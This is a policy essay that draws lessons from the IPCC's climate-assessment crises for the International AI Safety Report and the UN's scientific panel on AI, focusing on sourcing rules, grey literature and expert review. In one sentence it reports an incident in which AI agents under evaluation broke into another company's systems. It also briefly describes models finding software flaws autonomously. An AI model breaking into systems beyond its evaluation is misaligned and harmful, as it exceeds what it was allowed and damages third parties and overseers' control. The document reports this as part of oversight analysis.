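# Lessons from the IPCC's credibility crises for international AI risk assessments

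## What happened to the IPCC in 2009 and 2010, and which AI assessments face similar risks

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The most damaging period in its history ran from November 2009 to August 2010. An intruder released private emails by scientists who had contributed to its reports, critics found a false claim about Himalayan glaciers in its latest assessment, and its leaders were slow to respond. A council of national science academies then reviewed the IPCC's procedures, and the IPCC changed many of them.

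Two international efforts now do for artificial intelligence (AI) roughly what the IPCC does for climate. The International AI Safety Report (AI Safety Report) is a series the British government commissioned after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel) is a group of 40 experts the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Both are new, and governments and some very rich companies have a great deal at stake in their subject.

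### How the IPCC makes an assessment

An assessment is a report in which experts judge the state of existing research for governments, without doing new research. The IPCC judges which studies count, how far they agree and how confident readers can be in the result. Ministers cannot check these judgements, so they have to trust the procedure behind them. A lapse in an IPCC report can therefore become an international story even if it would pass unnoticed in an ordinary journal article.

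Governments take part at both the start and the end of the IPCC's procedure. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) describes how the IPCC works and considers what a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance could copy from it. The IPCC's 195 member governments meet twice a year. They decide to produce a report, approve its outline, nominate authors and elect a bureau of 40 experts to lead the work. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and Working Group III ways of limiting it. A full cycle takes five to eight years; the IPCC has completed six and is working on its seventh. The permanent secretariat in Geneva has only 15 people, though each working group also has a small technical support unit for the length of a cycle.

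Volunteers write the IPCC's reports. At the time of the crisis, more than a thousand scientists drafted and reviewed them, according to the science academies' review, the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010). Outside experts comment on the first full draft, the authors revise it, and the same experts comment on the second draft, this time alongside governments. Each chapter has two or more review editors from outside the author team, who check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments, but the lead authors have the final say over its content. Drafts of the Fourth Assessment Report (2007) drew 90,000 comments, or a few thousand per chapter.

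The full reports are far too long for most officials to read, so each comes with a short Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates agree on the summary one sentence at a time, a procedure called line-by-line approval. Hughes and colleagues note that delegates have reworded some passages and removed others, and that accounts of the manoeuvring have reached the press. But the procedure also commits governments to the summary, because they cannot easily disown a sentence they have agreed to. Governments do not approve the underlying chapters line by line, and the glacier claim was in one of those chapters.

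### From the stolen emails to the academies' review

In November 2009, less than three weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia began to circulate online. An intruder whom police never identified had copied them from a university server. Critics picked out phrases that seemed to show researchers misrepresenting data, and others in which scientists discussed resisting requests for their data or keeping papers they thought poor out of an IPCC report. The IPCC had neither written nor held the emails, but it suffered because many of the correspondents, who included prominent climate scientists, had contributed to its assessments.

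The IPCC itself made the glacier error. In its 2007 report, the Working Group II chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The chapter cited a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation group that campaigns on climate change. No peer-reviewed study supported the date. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors left it in. The IPCC's chair at first dismissed criticism of what it had published on the glaciers. On 20 January 2010, the IPCC withdrew the claim, expressed regret and conceded that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

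By then critics were searching the rest of the 2007 report, and they found other mistakes. The InterAcademy Council cited opinion polls in the United States and Britain that showed public confidence in climate science falling. The polls cannot separate the effect of the emails from that of the glacier error, because the two stories broke within weeks of each other and the press usually covered them together.

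The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency concluded that the errors in the Working Group II report did not affect the assessment's key findings, and the US National Research Council also found the science sound. Several British inquiries examined the emails in 2010: a House of Commons committee reported in March, a scientific panel under the geologist Ron Oxburgh in April, and a review under the former civil servant Muir Russell in July. None found fraud, but the Commons committee and the Russell review criticised the university for a lack of openness, especially in its handling of requests for information. The IPCC and the scientists around it lost a good deal of public trust even though nobody had fabricated anything and the assessment's main conclusion was sound.

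In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. The council appointed a committee of twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. Their brief covered procedures, management and communication, but not climate science. The committee met three times, took evidence from more than 400 people and sent its draft to twelve outside reviewers. It published the report on 30 August 2010. The IPCC welcomed the findings the same day in *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Receives Results of Independent Review* (2010) and promised to take them to its October plenary.

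Shapiro's committee judged the IPCC's process successful overall. Its main complaint was that the IPCC's management had hardly changed since 1988, although the work had grown enormously. All major decisions had to wait for the plenary, which then met once a year, and the bureau had too narrow a role and met too seldom to make decisions in between. The committee therefore asked for a small executive committee that could act between plenaries, for example to approve minor corrections to published reports. Three of the executive committee's members would be independent, including people from outside climate science. Shapiro's committee also asked for an executive director to run the secretariat.

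Other recommendations concerned the reports' content. The committee wanted review editors to use the authority they already had, the IPCC to publish its criteria for choosing authors, and authors to document that they had considered the full range of thoughtful views. It sharply criticized the Working Group II summary, where authors had attached "high confidence" to statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute. Because of this problem, correcting the wrong date and every other factual error in the 2007 report could still have left readers too confident in parts of it.

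The IPCC acted on much of this. Hughes and colleagues write that it now has an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a mechanism for dealing with errors. They argue that the IPCC learned, and that a new panel should build in the capacity to learn from the start.

### The two AI assessments

Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" came before the UN Panel, and their designers mostly argued about how much of the IPCC to copy. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposed two tracks, one broad and led by the UN, the other independent and confined to the science of AI's risks. A year later the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, proposed a single UN structure. Its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) would have a committee of experts draft the annual report and a separate advisory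 council review it. The council could add dissenting footnotes and, with the support of two-thirds of its members, change the wording. The proposal presented this as a way to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. This is a milder version of line-by-line approval, since a single objector could not hold up a sentence. Neither of the bodies that now exist gives anyone outside the expert group the power to change the wording.

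The AI Safety Report came first. Britain, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. The UK government said at the outset that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the report's guiding principles. The report covers only what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they bring and how well safeguards work, and it makes no policy recommendations.

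The UN Panel has a wider brief, which is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its reports, too, must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all member states.

The two assessments appoint people differently. Bengio, as Chair of the AI Safety Report, picks its writers and senior advisers. Governments nominate the members of a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which for the 2026 edition had representatives of 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD. For the UN Panel, the Secretary-General ran an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. He recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly voted to appoint them for three-year terms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's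 *FAQ* lists 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, with no more than two members of the same nationality. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, as co-chairs.

Control of the text matters more than any of this because it determines who answers for a mistake. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the Chair the final say on scope, writers and wording. Members of the advisory panel meet at least twice per report and comment on drafts. If they still disagree with the near-final version, they can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules covered only the first report, in its interim and final versions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) describe the arrangement for the second slightly differently in *International AI Safety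 Report 2026*, writing that the experts "collectively had full discretion" over the content.

The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write its report jointly. In their preliminary report (2026), they claim a broad consensus and add that no member has to endorse every point. In the same disclaimer, they affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The error is harmless, but it appears in the paragraph that defines what the members agreed to, and it suggests they had little time for checking.

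Governments and UN bodies do supply the staff. The AI Safety Report's secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and the UK government (2025) has promised to keep providing it until the report has a long-term international home. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The Panel says this secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. Three editing and drafting staff from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on substance and to their university on administration.

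The AI Safety Report has the longer publication record. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report on 29 January 2025. Two shorter "key updates" followed that year, the second on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). More than 100 experts contributed to the second full report, which came out on 3 February 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing, gives its length as 220 pages, with 1,451 references.

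The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its members produced the report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. On 21 September they published their first thematic brief, a short report on a single issue that comes out between annual reports. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an advance unedited version. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, scheduled for May 2027 in New York according to the UN Panel's *Preliminary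 Report* page.

The two bodies overlap more than their charters suggest. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel uses the AI Safety Report as a source. The Panel's governance chapter opens with the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments must either act on AI before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late, and cites the 2026 AI Safety Report for it. The same claim appearing in both places should therefore not count as two independent confirmations. An error in one could also pass into the other with a citation attached, which is how the 2035 date got from a campaign report into the IPCC's.

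### How far the comparison holds

The table compares the three bodies. In it, "grey literature" means material outside peer-reviewed publishing, such as company reports, preprints, blog posts and campaign reports.

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | Five to eight years | About one year, with shorter updates between | One year, with thematic briefs between; about three months for the preliminary report |
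| Role of governments | Approve the outline, nominate authors, comment on drafts, agree the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but cannot block wording | Appoint the members through the General Assembly; no approval of the text |
| Source of evidence | Mostly peer-reviewed research, some grey literature | Peer-reviewed research and much grey literature | Peer-reviewed research and much grey literature |
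| Degree of expert agreement | Very high on human-caused warming, lower on regional impacts | Uneven; the rules require authors to report disagreement | "Broad consensus" among members, with a list of questions they cannot yet answer |

The shorter cycle limits what the AI bodies can copy from the IPCC. Two formal rounds of review, with thousands of comments on each chapter, do not fit into three months. The UN Panel's 40 members also have less capacity than a network of more than a thousand people, and they have to cover seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety. But a body that publishes every year, with briefs in between, can correct a mistake much sooner than the IPCC did, provided someone is responsible for noticing it. The 2035 date stood in print for almost three years, and the IPCC's next full assessment was still years away.

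The difference in governments' role matters less for accuracy than it seems to. Delegates never voted on the glacier claim, because it was in a chapter and not in the summary, so line-by-line approval gave no protection against it. The AI bodies therefore lose little accuracy by not having such approval, but they do lose governments' ownership of the findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels depend on a balance between credibility and political legitimacy, and decline when they lose it. When the IPCC came under attack in 2010, 194 governments belonged to it and had approved its summaries. No government has approved a sentence of either AI assessment, and any of them can reject the findings without consequence. The IPCC's record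 of surviving political attack is therefore a weaker guide for the AI bodies than its record of making and correcting mistakes.

The IPCC's experience with evidence is more relevant to the AI bodies because they rely more heavily on sources that have not been peer-reviewed. The glacier error came from a campaign report, which was an unusual source for an IPCC chapter. The AI bodies have to manage this kind of sourcing throughout their reports, since much of what anyone knows about the newest systems comes from the companies that build them. The UK government accepted from the start that not all of the AI Safety Report's sources would be peer-reviewed, and the UN Panel's reference list includes safety policies and technical reports by Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers.

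The comparison is weakest on expert agreement. William Anderegg and colleagues reported in 2010 that about 97 per cent of the most active climate researchers accepted the IPCC's central finding on human-caused warming. Experts have no comparable agreement on most of the large questions about AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and economic growth and how far it raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. On growth, the panel cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add no more than 0.71 per cent to productivity over ten years and Goldman Sachs's estimate that it could raise global GDP by 7 per cent. The two figures measure different things, but they would still be far apart if they used the same measure.

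This agreement among experts saved the IPCC's credibility in 2010. Outside bodies could recheck the main findings and report that they stood, so readers could see the glacier error as one bad paragraph in a very long report. An AI assessment with a comparable error in its chapter on, for example, loss of control over AI systems could not count on outside review to restore its credibility in the same way, because the experts checking it would not agree on the right answer.

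## Deciding which evidence to admit: company reports, preprints and other grey literature

Recovering from a serious mistake would be hard for an AI assessment, so the choice of evidence needs particular care. The IPCC never had the simplest rule, which would be to admit only peer-reviewed research. The academies that reviewed its work in 2010 advised against that rule, even though the IPCC had just made its most damaging error by relying on a campaign group's report.

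### Why the IPCC used grey literature

In peer review, independent specialists check a study before a journal publishes it. Paul Edwards, in *Peer Review*, calls this a bedrock norm of science, while conceding that its quality varies and that it has no universal standards. Peer-reviewed journals publish most of what physicists learn about the atmosphere, but much less of what engineers, farmers and power companies learn about coping with a changing climate or cutting emissions, because few of them write for journals.

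The IPCC's working groups have differed widely in how much they rely on peer-reviewed journals. The InterAcademy Council cites an analysis by Bjurström and Polk of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's Third Assessment Report (2001). Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references in Working Group I (physical science), 59 per cent in Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) and 36 per cent in Working Group III (limiting climate change). These figures do not cover the 2007 report, which contained the glacier error. A guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2010) attributed the pattern to the weakness of the social sciences in climate research. These disciplines were short of funds and supplied only 12 per cent of the 2001 report's references.

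Volunteers organised by No Frakking Consensus (2010), a blog hostile to the IPCC, made a cruder count for the 2007 report. They classed 5,587 of its 18,531 references, or 30 per cent, as not peer-reviewed. They put everything outside academic journals into one group, so a World Bank data set counted the same as a campaign leaflet. But the blog could contrast its figure with the words of an unnamed official, quoted in the *Guardian*, who wanted the IPCC to make the indefensible claim that 99 per cent of its science was peer-reviewed. The IPCC would have been better off publishing its own count, with an explanation, before its critics published theirs.

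### What the rules required in 2007

The IPCC adopted rules for unpublished and unreviewed sources in 1999, largely so that authors could draw on what private companies knew about adaptation and cutting emissions. An author who wanted to cite such a source had to assess it critically, and the whole chapter team had to review its quality and validity before using any result from it. The author then sent the working group's co-chairs a copy, the names of one or two people who could answer questions, and a note on whether the underlying data were publicly available. The co-chairs indexed the copies and supplied them to any reviewer who asked. Review editors had to make sure that authors chose and used such sources consistently. The reference list had to mark each one as unpublished or unreviewed.

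Authors ignored much of this. Shapiro's committee searched the 2007 reports and found few references with the note, although thousands came from outside the journals. It also concluded that the Asia chapter's authors had not properly evaluated the WWF report behind the glacier passage. Two peer-reviewed papers, one from 2005, described glaciers thickening or expanding in the Karakoram, the range at the western end of the region. Anyone who had read them would have hesitated over the 2035 date. The chapter's authors used grey literature on a question that the journals had addressed, which is much harder to excuse than using it to fill a gap.

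### What changed after 2010, and why the IPCC did not impose a ban

The committee thought the written procedures were adequate but wanted them to be stricter and more specific. In its summary of the review, the InterAcademy Council said more bluntly that authors did not follow the guidelines and that the guidelines were too vague. It asked the IPCC to specify which kinds of literature were unacceptable, give better guidance on evaluating the rest and enforce the labelling. Many respondents to the committee's questionnaire wanted to exclude blogs, newspaper articles, press releases, reports by advocacy groups and proprietary data.

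The IPCC had begun to act before the review was finished. According to notes for its October 2010 plenary (IPCC, 2010), the working groups had already issued joint guidance on the use of literature to authors working on two special reports. The IPCC formally changed its procedures at Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011). According to IISD, a think tank that reports on environmental negotiations, the new rules covered literature from all sources and gave authors extra responsibility when they used grey literature.

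A later version of the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2018) covers the subject in a separate annex. Authors must prioritize peer-reviewed work where it exists. They may use reports from governments, industry and research institutions if they have checked that the quality is good enough. They may not cite blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications, and they should generally avoid newspapers and magazines as sources of scientific information.

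A complete ban on grey literature would have kept out the mistaken 2035 date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers, but also much evidence that the IPCC needed. According to the InterAcademy Council's review committee, Working Group I would have lost very large data sets and detailed model results. Working Group II would have lost reports from farmers' cooperatives, government agencies, the World Bank and UN bodies, and Working Group III would have lost company reports and information from the International Energy Agency. The committee also thought indigenous knowledge could help authors judge whether some ways of adapting to climate change would work.

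Authors can also leave a question open, an option people tend to forget when they argue about banning grey literature. Governments often ask about subjects with little peer-reviewed research, such as the cost of adaptation. The committee advised that scientists should not feel obliged to offer an assessment where no reliable information exists. Authors should be more willing to leave a question open when the only source has an interest in the answer.

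### Why AI assessments depend on such sources even more

AI research circulates as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review or without it. Conferences and journals review many of them later, but by then the systems have changed. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, posted a study of how long a task AI agents can complete. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists both that version and the conference paper, which it dates 2026, in its references. The panel also cites a peer-reviewed comparison in which AI agents beat human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. It adds that systems have improved since, so readers should take the result as a minimum. An assessment limited to peer-reviewed work would describe last year's systems accurately but give governments little information about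 those now on sale.

Researchers can revise or withdraw a preprint after an assessment has cited it, but an outsider can usually read the method and try to repeat it. A harder problem is that AI companies hold much of the data. They know what their models did in internal tests, how customers use those models and how much help a model had when it produced an impressive result. The panel notes that private firms built 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some methods of examining a model need access to its internal workings, and only the company can grant that access if the model is closed.

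Excluding proprietary data, press releases and blogs, as the IPCC's respondents proposed, would therefore do far more damage to an AI assessment. It would lose most of what companies disclose about their newest models, as well as METR's first report. Format is a poor guide to quality in this field. A blog post by an independent tester who publishes the method can be better evidence than a polished technical report by the company selling the system. An assessor has to ask who is making the claim, what they gain from it and whether anybody else could check it.

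### The AI Safety Report's rules

The UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) commits the writers to openness, transparency and "evidence-based evaluation". These principles are sound, but they would not help a writer decide whether to cite a particular company's launch announcement.

The interim report of May 2024 was more specific. It said it would cite only high-quality sources and listed the criteria. A source should make an original contribution, deal fairly with existing research, discuss objections in good faith, explain its methods and their limits, and have had some influence among scientists. The full report of January 2025 added an asterisk in the reference list to mark anything published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies.

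The asterisk takes almost no effort to add, and it is the kind of label that the IPCC's authors mostly left out in 2007. But it is in the reference list, and a minister reading a sentence about what a model can do will not search through hundreds of references to see whether the source has one. Influence is also a doubtful test of quality, because the announcement of a famous model will be influential whether or not it is right.

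The UN Panel set out no sourcing rule in its preliminary report, and one part of that report shows why it needs one.

### A worked case: the UN Panel's box on cyber capabilities

In its chapter on security, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devotes a box of more than a page to the "dangerous cybercapabilities" of the most advanced models, above all Anthropic's Mythos. Within a few weeks of testing, it writes, such models "autonomously discovered" many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gives five examples:

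- A model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data.
- It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated testing tools had run 5 million times without noticing anything.
- Starting from publicly known flaws in Linux, a model wrote reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.
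- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went from fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 to fixing 423 in April 2026.
- On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software, new models succeeded in 83.1 per cent of 1,507 tasks, against 66.6 per cent for the previous generation.

Earlier in the same document, the panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own products. It says that without independent testing, assurance of safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

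Within a week, a security blogger's post on flyingpenguin, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, pointed out the contradiction and objected that the box rests on three self-interested documents. Anthropic published two of them, a technical report on Mythos and the announcement of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. The third is a blog post by Mozilla, a Glasswing participant. The blogger also objects that the panel did not mention results from AISLE, a security company, although it was still drafting when they appeared and its mandate is to record disagreement. AISLE reported in April 2026 that eight freely downloadable models could reproduce the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and that one of them recovered the whole OpenBSD attack for very little money. The blogger proposes a rule that "no capability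 claim enters a UN scientific assessment on vendor citation alone".

The blogger's account of the box differs a little from what the reference list shows. In the box, the panel cites the Glasswing announcement, Mozilla's post and, on a separate point about biological threats, an update of the AI Safety Report. It cites Anthropic's technical report only elsewhere, for example for a sentence about cyber defence. The blogger is also wrong that the panel's evidence stops at Anthropic's launch on 7 April, since Mozilla wrote its post in May.

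But the check reveals a worse problem than the blogger alleged. Four of the five examples have no reference, so a reader can't trace who says that a model found the OpenBSD flaw or who ran the CyberGym test. Only the Firefox example has a source, and the panel miscalculates the change as a 1,000 per cent surge. A rise from between 20 and 30 to 423 is an increase of roughly 1,300 to 2,000 per cent. The panel also describes the figures as a rate of discovery when they count repairs.

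The panel has a reasonable defence. The developers had limited these models to a select group of partners, so hardly anyone else could have tested them in the spring of 2026. If the panel had left the subject out, it would have told governments nothing about a serious development in computer security just before their first Global Dialogue. Some of the claims are also easier to check than most company claims. OpenBSD, FFmpeg, Linux and Firefox are open-source projects, so anyone can read the code, and their maintainers know whether a reported flaw was real. A company can exaggerate a test score much more easily than it can invent a flaw in someone else's operating system. As a partner, Mozilla has an interest in the story, but it is also the best source on how many bugs it fixed.

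AISLE's results undermine the box less than the blogger thinks. The post calls the OpenBSD claim false and disproven. If a cheap model can also find the flaw, that counts against the idea that only the most advanced models are dangerous, but the flaw was still real and people had missed it for 27 years. The strength of AISLE's evidence also depends on how much help the cheaper models had, because recognising a fault in a short passage of code is far easier than finding it in an entire operating system. These are good reasons to describe AISLE's work and its limits rather than leave it out, particularly as governments would draw a different lesson if attackers could already do this with free software.

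So the defence succeeds for the existence of the flaws but fails for much of the rest. Only Anthropic knows how far its model worked "autonomously", yet the panel used that word under the UN's name without attributing it to anyone.

### Sorting the panel's references

The cyber box could be an exception, so the table sorts every work in the panel's reference list by kind. The list has 386 numbered entries, but 45 of them repeat a work already listed, which leaves 341 separate works. For example, references 130 and 131 are the same paper in *Science*, and one Council of Europe guidance note appears four times.

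| Kind of source | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 139 | 41% |
| Preprints and working papers | 43 | 13% |
| Developer-supplied | 28 | 8% |
| Official | 67 | 20% |
| Other | 64 | 19% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. The count follows these rules:

- Each work counts once, in the version the panel cites. Versions with different titles, such as METR's post and its conference paper, count separately.
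- Peer-reviewed works include journal articles, conference and workshop papers, and law review articles.
- Developer-supplied works are those that come from an AI company or its partners, including preprints by company staff. An article by company staff in a journal counts as peer-reviewed.
- Official works come from governments, parliaments, regulators and intergovernmental bodies, and include working papers by the International Monetary Fund and the AI Safety Report, which a government commissioned.
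- Everything else is "other": news, books, think tanks, campaign groups, consultancies and independent testers.

Some preprints have authors from both companies and universities, so the figures for preprints and developers could each be off by three or four.

The panel's share of peer-reviewed work, 41 per cent, falls between those of Working Groups II and III in 2001. The comparison favours the panel, because its figure includes conference and workshop papers, whereas Bjurström and Polk counted only journal articles. Still, 41 per cent is normal for a subject that extends well beyond the laboratory, and a critic who called it a scandal would be repeating the volunteers' mistake of 2010.

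Many of the 28 works from developers, which make up 8 per cent of the total, are harmless. Eleven appear in a box on open-source AI, where they show little more than that a given model exists. Four more are the companies' own safety policies, and a company such as Anthropic is the best source for what its own policy is. The remaining 13 are a mixture of research by company staff and claims about the companies' products or operations, and the panel treats these inconsistently.

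The panel handled one company's figure very well in a footnote on the number of people using AI. It writes that OpenAI "reports" nearly one billion weekly users of ChatGPT, and adds that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms. It was less careful when it stated that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so it applied one company's announcement to the industry.

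The executive summary omits even the good footnote and states without qualification that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers that summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. As the blogger at flyingpenguin points out, an official who reads Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish gets the conclusions without the footnotes and references.

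Company claims can also arrive indirectly. The panel reports that an AI health assistant reached 93 per cent accuracy in sorting patients, against 85 per cent for a foreign rival. Its source is a trade magazine article about a product from Sber, a Russian bank and AI developer. The magazine falls under "other" in the table, although the figures probably came from the company.

Peer review also does not guarantee that a source supports the sentence that cites it. The panel says that teachers have seen gains from well-designed AI tools, but cites a 2017 journal article about the One Laptop per Child programme. It also claims that synthetic media make it harder to tell real content from fake, but cites a paper on how far code-writing models memorise their training data. Two other entries in the reference list have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be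 wrong. These are small errors in a hurried report, but hostile readers look for them, and an assistant would have caught them by spending a week checking the references.

### A graded rule for admitting evidence

The IPCC's experience and the cyber box both suggest that assessors should judge which claims a source can support, rather than whether it is good enough to cite. The table shows one way to do this.

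| Source | What it may support alone | What needs further evidence | How to label it in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed study | A finding about the systems and period it covers | Claims about newer systems | Name the systems and the year of the test |
| Preprint, working paper or results posted by an independent tester | A provisional finding, once a specialist on the panel has checked the method | Any headline finding | "Preliminary", with the date of the version |
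| Developer or its partner | What the company did, promised or says it measured | How capable, safe or widely used its product is | "Anthropic reports that…", and whether outsiders could test it |
| Official document | What a law, policy or official statistic says | Whether the policy works | Name the body and the date |
| News, campaign group, think tank or consultancy | That an event took place or that somebody made a claim | Any figure or forecast | Name the publisher and any interest it has |

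A claim belongs in the row of whoever first made it. The trade magazine's figures for the health assistant would go in the developer's row, and an author who could not trace a number to its source would have to leave it out. This rule would have kept out the 2035 date, because tracing it would have turned up no study that supported it.

When an assessment includes a developer's claim, someone who did not write the passage should also search for contrary evidence. This is especially important on a panel that, like the UN's, includes employees of AI companies. If the search finds a failed replication or a cheaper one, the text should mention it in the same paragraph as the claim. A label such as "Anthropic reports that" must stay with the claim in the summary and in every translation, and if there is no room for the label, the claim should be left out.

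The IPCC's old system for filing unpublished sources is also worth reviving. Authors had to submit a copy of each source and name someone who could answer questions about it. The copy matters even more for an AI assessment, because companies rewrite their web pages. But the IPCC already had these rules in writing in 2007 and they made little difference, so someone outside the author team needs the power to hold back a sentence until its source is in order.

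The blogger's rule is stricter, since it would exclude a claim about what a system can do if only the vendor vouches for it. Nobody can get round it with careful wording, and it doesn't rely on journalists to keep phrases like "the company says", which they do drop. But it would prevent an assessment from discussing the newest systems for as long as their makers restrict access, which would let developers decide what the assessment may cover. Attribution seems the better choice for the body of a report. The stricter rule is right for the headline findings, because governments will quote them and a company's word is not enough to support them.

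Under the graded rule, most of the cyber box could have stayed, though it would have been slightly longer and less dramatic. The panel would have stated the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws as facts once it had confirmed them with the software's maintainers. It would have attributed the word "autonomously" to Anthropic and the CyberGym scores to whoever ran the test. It would have presented the Firefox figures as Mozilla's own count, noted that Mozilla was a partner in the project, and given AISLE's results a sentence or two.

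## Organising expert review and giving review editors authority

Someone has to enforce rules about sources, and at the IPCC much of that work fell to the review editors. Outside reviewers helped with the 2007 report by questioning the glacier passage before publication, but the authors printed it anyway. An AI assessment has far less time for review than the IPCC had, so its organisers need to know which steps could have caught the error and which mostly produce paperwork.

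### The IPCC's review, step by step

The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* of its reports divide review into three stages. In the last, governments alone review the Summary for Policymakers, so a chapter like the one on Asia goes through only the first two. For its authors, the work runs as follows:

1. They send a first full draft to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment and should have at least six.
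2. They revise the chapter and send the second draft to the experts again and, for the first time, to governments.
3. They write a reply to each comment, stating whether they accept it and what they have changed.
4. The review editors compare the comments with the replies and the new text, then report in writing to the working group's co-chairs.
5. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies.

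The IPCC (2024) assigns two to four review editors to each chapter. The editors check how authors handle comments, advise them on contentious issues, and make sure the text reflects genuine controversies. They attend the meetings at which authors work through the comments, but they take no part in the drafting and can't remove text. If significant scientific differences remain, the editors must ensure that an annex to the report describes them.

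Writing and reviewing an IPCC report takes a lot of people. The 2013 Working Group I report had 50 review editors and 209 lead authors, or roughly one editor for every four lead authors, according to Hicks and Ward's account of how the IPCC writes its reports. More than 600 other scientists contributed text.

The IPCC has made its review records more open. Under the IPCC (2008) rules, review comments had to stay in an open archive for at least five years, but readers who lived far from the archive had difficulty using it. In its amended procedures, the IPCC (2013) promised to put drafts, comments and replies on its website as soon as possible after finishing a report. Authors now write their replies knowing that reviewers and hostile bloggers will be able to read them.

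### How the glacier paragraph survived

The published comments on the Asia chapter show two reviewers came close to identifying the error. Hayley Fowler, a hydrologist at Newcastle University, was not sure the passage was true of the very large glaciers in the Karakoram. She referred the authors to a 2005 paper by the geographer Kenneth Hewitt, who had found those glaciers expanding. The authors replied that they had been unable to obtain the references she suggested and would consider them for the final version.

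The Japanese government called the statement about 2035 very important and asked how certain it was and which level of the IPCC's likelihood scale "very high" corresponded to. The authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but the published chapter still gave the date as 2035 and the likelihood as "very high".

Neither reviewer said outright that the date was wrong, but following up either comment would have revealed the problem. Anyone who tried to answer the Japanese government would have had to trace the date, which led back to a campaign group's report. Even a review editor who knew nothing about glaciers could have noticed that the paragraph contradicted itself. Right after the sentence about the glaciers disappearing, the authors wrote that their area would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, which is larger than Portugal.

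The authors answered both comments, so anyone who checked only that every comment had a reply would have found nothing wrong. In one reply, they put off work that nobody made sure they finished. In the other, they reported revisions that didn't answer the reviewer's question. To catch either problem, an editor would have had to compare the reply with the final text and, in Fowler's case, insist that somebody obtain the paper.

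Shapiro's committee, which reviewed the IPCC for the InterAcademy Council, attributed this largely to authors having to answer thousands of comments on a tight schedule. They did not always consider the comments carefully, so they could overlook errors that a reviewer had spotted. On the glaciers, the committee concluded that authors had not considered some comments adequately or fully explained their decisions, and the review editors had not made them do so.

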